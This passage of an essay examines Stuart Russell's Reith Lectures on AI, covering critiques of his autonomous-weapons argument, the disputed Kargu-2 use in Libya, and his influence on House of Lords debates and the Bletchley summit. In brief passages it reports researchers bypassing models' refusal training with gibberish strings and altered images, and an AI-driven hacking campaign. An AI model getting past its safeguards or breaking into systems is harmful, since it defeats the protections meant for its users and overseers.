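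The BBC has since moved further from judging impartiality by the airtime each side receives. Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reports that the BBC's 2025 rules base impartiality on "good judgement" rather than a "mathematical formula". The rules also direct producers to refer personal-view documentaries on controversial subjects to a senior adviser, so a similar lecture might now get closer scrutiny before broadcast.

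### Supply trucks and planning tools

Scott's objection to the title is better supported. The BBC promised a talk on the future role of AI in warfare, but he thought listeners got "Why Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems are a Bad Thing". The World Socialist Movement's summary of the lecture largely supports him. According to the summary, Russell mentioned drone swarms and self-driving tanks and submarines, then concentrated on weapons that hunt people. The summary contains nothing about supplies or planning.

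Scott expects armies to use AI mostly behind the lines. Combat troops made up 28 per cent of the US Army in 1918 but only 11 per cent of its force in Iraq in 2005. Most of the others work in supply, repair or medical care, and AI could help them by predicting when an engine will fail or driving a supply truck. He thinks driverless trucks are much more likely in the near future than swarms of killer drones.

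His evidence for this is weaker. He quotes the defence journalist Sydney Freedberg on how badly AI copes with mud, dust and ditches at the front. But Freedberg says in the same passage that the problem is much simpler for drones flying through empty air, and the small weapons Russell describes also fly.

Scott also wanted Russell to discuss software that helps commanders make decisions. Such software lists the options, estimates how likely each possible result is, and compares the benefits and drawbacks. Scott argued that AI works best when it aids a human decision, and that better planning might shorten wars and save lives.

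Russell should have covered software that suggests targets for an officer to approve, because the officer may be formally in charge but have little real control. An officer who has to approve 100 targets an hour has 36 seconds for each. Somebody must also tell the software which outcomes to count as bad, which raises the problem of badly chosen objectives that Russell described in his first lecture. Covering this software would have been fairer to the armed forces, though it might well have made the lecture more alarming.

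### What a ban would cover

Scott called Russell's position, "that we must stop all research in the field", arguably naive because Britain's adversaries would be less scrupulous. If "the field" means military AI, Scott misread Russell. Before the Lords committee, Russell repeated a point from his Reith lecture, that "this is not about the general morality of defence research". He added that people whose taxes pay someone to die for them can hardly call it moral to refuse to help protect that person. In the 2022 essay, he also said he was not talking about remotely piloted drones or anti-missile systems, and that some military uses of AI, such as better detection of surprise attacks, could be beneficial.

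If Scott meant research on autonomous weapons, he was closer to being right. When Human Rights Watch asked Russell to support its campaign in 2013, he suggested a professional rule against designing algorithms that can decide to kill people. Researchers who followed that rule would have to give up some work.

The treaty that Russell described to the Lords committee was more limited. It would ban physical weapons rather than software, which he thought it was "probably futile" to try to contain because much of what a weapon needs is already public. The committee's chair, Lord Lisvane, asked how an inspector could recognise an autonomous weapon if it differed from a piloted one only in its code. Russell proposed that piloted weapons should have a physical gap between the onboard computer and the firing circuit, so that a software update could not make them autonomous. Inspectors could also compare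 the number of weapons with the number of piloting stations, and a government with 100,000 drones but only 500 stations would have to explain the difference.

Terrorists could still convert a few civilian drones, but Russell said that human pilots would do better at this scale. He wanted a ban to stop mass production, and that aim also weakens Scott's complaint that a ban would prevent research into defences. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Russell gave as a model, allows research on protection against the weapons it bans.

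Scott's point about adversaries is harder to answer. Russell replied that people who want these weapons tend to imagine that only their own side will have them, a mistake he calls the "sole ownership fallacy". The weapons protect soldiers only until the enemy gets them too. Cheap ones would help weak states and terrorists most, so he argued that the major powers would be safer if nobody made them. American scientists made the same argument about biological weapons in a 1966 letter to President Johnson, and President Nixon renounced those weapons three years later.

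The precedent also supports Scott's argument, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. That treaty has no inspectors, which supports the checks Russell described, but rival powers would have to agree to them. Russell told the Lords that western countries would have to face the question of China if an arms race began. In the essay he had already considered a compromise that would ban only small weapons and let the major powers keep autonomous submarines and aircraft. He thought this was better than nothing but feared it would normalise letting machines decide whom to kill.

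Both men thought British officers were reluctant to hand such decisions to machines. Scott said he had seen no desire for lethal autonomous weapons among the military people he knew in cyber work. Russell warned the Lords committee that the word "autonomous" could mislead. The British government reserved it for machines able to understand "higher-level intent" and called most of the rest automated. An officer using that definition could truthfully say that nobody wanted autonomous weapons while the army bought weapons that other countries call autonomous.

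### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Scott wrote in a paper that Russell might be discussing "a currently non-existent threat". Yet the same paper notes that a Kargu-2, the current model of the Turkish weapon Russell cited, had already been used in Libya. Scott may have meant swarms of thousands, which nobody had launched, but Russell's claim that people could buy autonomous weapons required only one working product.

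The Libyan story comes from a March 2021 report by a United Nations panel of experts, which Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints for law students. The panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating fighters in 2020. It added that operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data link. These statements do not establish which weapon hit whom, or whether any Kargu-2 chose its own target. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* reports that the claim rests on a single confidential source, though its headline includes no caveat.

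Experts quoted in Rešlová's case disagreed about whether the Kargu-2 had been used autonomously. Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel's report "heavily implies" that it had, while Jack McDonald of King's College London said that nobody necessarily knew. Kallenborn also pointed out that a Kargu-2 looks the same from outside whether or not a person is steering it. Russell went further than the evidence in his 2022 essay when he wrote that the fighters were "autonomously" hunted down, a word that does not appear in the panel's sentence.

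Turkey denied the story. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then head of the country's defence procurement agency, said that a human controls the drone's approach and gives the final order. He also said, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field." The manufacturer, STM, also denied the story, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

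Russell told the Lords committee that at talks in Geneva in May 2023 the Turkish ambassador had called the story a slander and said nobody had ever claimed the Kargu was autonomous. Russell had kept archived copies of the original advertisements, which described the Kargu as using face recognition to hit people autonomously. The advertisements do not prove that the weapon works, but they and Demir's admission support what Russell said in the lecture much better than the fighting in Libya does.

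The treaty Russell hoped for has still not reached formal negotiations. At a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Campaigners there said that armies were already using autonomous weapons technology in battle. The 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

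## The lectures in British public debate up to the Bletchley summit

In May 2022, members of the House of Lords debated AI for nearly two hours without using the word "existential". In July 2023, a minister, Viscount Camrose, told the House that the government would watch for existential risks from AI. Russell gave his lectures before both debates, and they may have contributed to this change and led Parliament to seek his advice. But ChatGPT, the open letters of 2023 and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings may have been enough without the lectures.

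Peers had already encountered the subject by December 2021. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee* (2021), a notice of a January hearing, lists a researcher from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk among the witnesses.

### Russell at Westminster before ChatGPT

Lord McFall of Alcluith, the Lord Speaker of the House of Lords, invited Russell to address peers in 2022. He mentions the invitation in PoliticsHome's *The House of Lords is ideally placed to answer the challenges*, an article for Parliament's magazine, *The House*. The article is undated, but he probably wrote it in spring 2023, because it discusses the open letter and the government white paper of that March and places the invitation "last year".

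Russell was due to give a Lord Speaker's lecture, "AI: Promise and Peril", on 18 October 2022. He previewed it in the same magazine with *Politicians must prepare for AI or face the consequences* (PoliticsHome). Much of the preview repeats the argument of the Reith Lectures, but it replaces the route-planner example with a self-driving car that, when told to go to Heathrow, may advise taking the train.

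Russell also adapted the argument for legislators. He began with biased systems, deepfakes and disinformation, which were similar to the harms that Dubhashi and Lappin had wanted governments to tackle in 2021. He counted more than 300 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and professional bodies and called most of them "bland platitudes". He praised the European Union for proposing to ban machines from impersonating people. He added that even if engineers learn to build safe AI, someone must stop everyone else from deploying the unsafe kind, which he thought might require an overhaul of security across the whole digital world.

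The date of the talk is the best evidence that the lectures mattered. The Lord Speaker thought Russell worth hearing less than a year after the broadcasts and six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But neither article mentions the Reith Lectures, and McFall does not explain why he chose Russell, who had also written a standard textbook and was a well-known campaigner on weapons. The talk can't have had Westminster's full attention either, since Liz Truss resigned as Prime Minister two days later.

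McFall's article also contains some of the best evidence for the other explanation. He wrote that AI "flew under the radar" for years, until new chat services and a fake picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket forced people to confront it. McFall had invited Russell to Westminster and hosted his talk there, so his account suggests that neither the talk nor the Reith Lectures had put AI high on Parliament's agenda.

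### Two debates in the House of Lords

Peers debated AI on 25 May 2022, nearly six months after the lectures, and again on 24 July 2023, nearly eight months after the release of ChatGPT. The table shows how often five words appear in the official record of each debate (Hansard 2022; Hansard 2023).

| Word | 25 May 2022 | 24 July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reith | 1 | 0 |
| Russell | 1 | 2 |
| Hinton | 0 | 3 |
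| existential | 0 | 12 |
| extinction | 0 | 3 |

In 2022 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had chaired the Lords' committee on AI, said in Parliament that Russell had "cogently" raised the question of limiting autonomous weapons in his second Reith lecture. No other mention of the lectures in Hansard has turned up. Clement-Jones was among the peers who knew most about AI, so his remark is weak evidence that the lectures reached a new audience. It also concerned weapons rather than Russell's main theme, the loss of control over AI.

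Neither use of "Russell" in 2023 refers to Stuart Russell. One refers to the Russell Group of universities, and the other to the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, a 1955 warning about nuclear weapons by Bertrand Russell, the first Reith lecturer. One of the twelve uses of "existential" is also about nuclear weapons.

The 2023 debate was longer, with 28 speakers to the 2022 debate's ten, but length alone cannot explain the rise from none to eleven. The motions also differed. In 2022 peers were discussing a committee's 2020 report, which dealt mainly with public trust, regulation and skills. The 2023 motion asked them to consider advanced AI and its risks, which invited talk of catastrophe. Peers' wish to hold such a debate is itself a sign of change, but because the motions differed, the table may overstate how much their opinions changed.

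Word counts also miss people who express the worry in other words. In 2022 Lord Browne of Ladyton quoted a retired general's view that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and feared an arms race in which the machines would carry on after the humans thought they had crossed the line. A peer who uses the word "existential" does not necessarily believe in the danger. In 2023 Lord Giddens used it when saying that he did not wholly agree with Hinton. Lord Rees of Ludlow, an astronomer who gave the 2010 Reith Lectures, thought the headlines about extinction might be scaremongering and worried more about the failure of networks that everyone depends on. Baroness Stowell of Beeston warned that scaremongering about the future could distract people from present risks and opportunities.

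The peers' silence about the Reith Lectures in July 2023 does not prove that they had missed or forgotten them. Four of the peers who spoke had heard Russell in person five weeks earlier, when he was the only witness at a June session of the weapons committee, and none of the four named him. One of them, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, devoted his speech to extinction and cited Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

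Peers sometimes credited a broadcast that had impressed them. Lord Browne said in 2022 that a podcast on killer robots should be compulsory listening for Members of Parliament. In 2023 Lord St John of Bletso described a podcast on the dangers of AI that he had heard the day before. Eleven of the 28 speakers in the same debate mentioned ChatGPT, and one had asked it to write part of his speech.

### What changed the government's mind

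The government's white paper of March 2023 proposed light regulation to attract AI companies to Britain. The New Statesman reported that by June ministers had begun briefing that they would take a harder line, after apocalyptic warnings from some scientists and public panic about ChatGPT. In *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, the law professor Albert Sanchez Graells (2023) wrote that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, into action. He pointed to a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

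The timing is strong evidence that the lectures were not the main cause of the government's change of tone. The government kept planning light regulation for fifteen months after the broadcasts, then changed its tone within three months. During those three months, Hinton left Google and began to warn publicly about AI, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

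Russell explained the change similarly in evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 19 September 2023. According to the transcript, *Large language models* (2023), he said that government attention had changed dramatically since March. He called that month's open letter, which asked for a pause in developing models more powerful than GPT-4, a "wake-up call". Baroness Featherstone agreed that the letter had alerted governments, and added that "ChatGPT woke up us commoners."

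The two explanations overlap, because Russell signed both the March letter and the extinction statement, and his arguments helped alarm ministers in 2023. But he was one of thousands of signatories, and he would surely have signed even if the BBC had never invited him to lecture.

A defender of the lectures could reply that people believe a warning more readily when they have heard the argument before. This is plausible, and such an influence would leave little trace in Hansard. The reply would be stronger if somebody in government had said that the lectures affected them this way, but no article has turned up in which a minister, an adviser or a journalist says so.

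### The effect on listeners

The BBC made the lectures for the public, so their main effect may have been on people who never spoke in Parliament. No survey of the listeners has been found. The nearest evidence is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a survey of an audience at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes before the audience joined in.

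Attendees answered the same questions on their phones before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 of them. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median answer rose by one band on a seven-band scale, from the band centred on 50 per cent to the one centred on 70 per cent. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

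People who had known least about the argument changed their views the most, as the table shows. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the argument before.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
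| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The result for newcomers is the relevant one for Radio 4, whose 2021 audience presumably included many of them. But it rests on 15 people who had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. The whole audience was far more worried at the start than AI researchers were in a 2023 survey, where the median estimate was 5 per cent, although the Harvard question also told people to assume that companies would face little outside interference. The study had no comparison group and no follow-up a month later, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the study's two authors.

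Russell's message also differed from that of Soares, who argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens everyone with extinction. Russell told his listeners that general-purpose AI was a long way off and that he had an idea for making it safe, which may have left some of them less worried than before.

### Russell's evidence in September 2023

Baroness Stowell, then chair of the Communications and Digital Committee, began the September session by asking whether large language models posed a limited or an existential risk. Phil Blunsom, an Oxford professor and chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, put them "in the limited risk space". He thought they could assist with crime, disinformation and threats to national security, but he saw no danger on the scale of nuclear proliferation or climate change. Blunsom had a commercial interest in the question because Cohere sells such models.

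Russell largely agreed with him about the models of 2023. He did not think they were on the direct path to superintelligence, but he called them "a piece of the puzzle" and said that working out where the piece fitted would be a very big step towards it. He thought the largest missing piece was the ability to make long-term plans in the real world. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, could look 60 or 70 moves ahead. For a robot that sends a command to its motors every thousandth of a second, looking 70 commands ahead covers only 0.07 seconds. People avoid this difficulty by planning in layers. They decide to attend a committee meeting, then decide how to get there, without consciously working out which foot to move first.

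Some of Russell's colleagues thought there might be as little as five years left to find a way of keeping control. He was more cautious, but could not be certain that more than twenty remained. This was more urgent than the "long way" of his first Reith Lecture.

Blunsom and Russell could both be right, because Blunsom was classifying existing models while Russell was asking what they might become part of. Lord Clement-Jones gave an example in January 2026, when he said that the AI company Anthropic had detected a large spying campaign in September 2025 in which AI carried out break-ins by itself (Hansard, 2026). Blunsom had listed cybercrime among the limited risks, but a break-in requires performing many steps in the right order, a modest version of the ability Russell had said was missing.

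Russell also extended the social media example from his first lecture. He said that AI systems that talk to hundreds of millions of people might slowly make western countries and China more hostile to each other, until they fought a nuclear war without knowing why. Lord Griffiths of Burry Port said that Russell had said all this with a smile and "frightened the life out of me."

The remedies he proposed to the committee differed from those in the Reith Lectures, and he did not mention the three principles. He asked for a law that people must always know whether they are dealing with a machine, and for a regulator that could recall an AI system as regulators had grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. A system would be disqualified for behaviour such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Developers could choose their own methods, but they would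 have to show in advance that their systems would not do these things, as the builder of a nuclear power station must show that the station is safe.

Russell had a practical reason for wanting proof. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but his research group and others had bypassed this training by adding a string of gibberish to the request. A picture of the Eiffel Tower, altered in ways nobody could see, also worked.

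One of Russell's complaints is awkward for the lectures. He had spent days that year in OECD meetings about a one-sentence definition of AI that the European Union planned to copy into law. The existing definition covered only systems with human-defined objectives, and Russell pointed out that this excluded ChatGPT. Yet he had told his Reith audiences that the danger comes from the objectives people put into machines, and he repeated this to the committee in this session. If nobody gave ChatGPT an objective in the relevant sense, his diagnosis needs restating for the kind of AI that had caught the public's attention. Its makers arguably did give it objectives, to predict the next word and then to please the people rating its answers, but these are quite different from a goal such as getting to Heathrow. His proposals for regulation avoid the difficulty because they depend on what a system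 does, regardless of its aims.

### The summit and its critics

In June 2023, Sunak agreed with President Biden that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, and he brought governments, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park at the start of November. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative peer, later told the House of Lords that representatives of 28 countries had attended. The meeting produced the Bletchley declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI, and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to test new models. It is not clear from these accounts what part, if any, Russell played in the summit.

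Georg Riekeles and Max von Thun complained in the *Guardian* article *Rishi Sunak’s AI plan has no teeth* that the summit had favoured "far-fetched existential risks over tangible everyday harms" and the views of big technology companies over those of civil society. They thought its biggest failure was that it offered nothing meaningful on reining in the dominant companies, which had agreed to safety testing, but only voluntarily. Riekeles and von Thun wanted governments to enforce competition law and impose tough obligations on these companies.

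Dubhashi and Lappin had made much the same case against Russell's lectures in the same newspaper two years earlier. By 2023 the complaint was about government policy, which gave it more force because a Prime Minister, unlike a lecturer, decides what officials work on.

The voluntary agreement is weak evidence that fear of extinction dominated the government's thinking. A government that expected AI to threaten human survival would probably not have let the companies choose whether to cooperate. Russell wanted compulsory rules, and had told the Lords six weeks before the summit that technology lobbyists had spent fifty years fending off almost every law that would affect their business models. He and the summit's critics disagreed about which dangers were far-fetched, but both wanted binding law, and the summit produced none.

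Peers have since discussed loss of control quite openly. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax asked ministers to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate on an international moratorium on developing it (Hansard, 2026).
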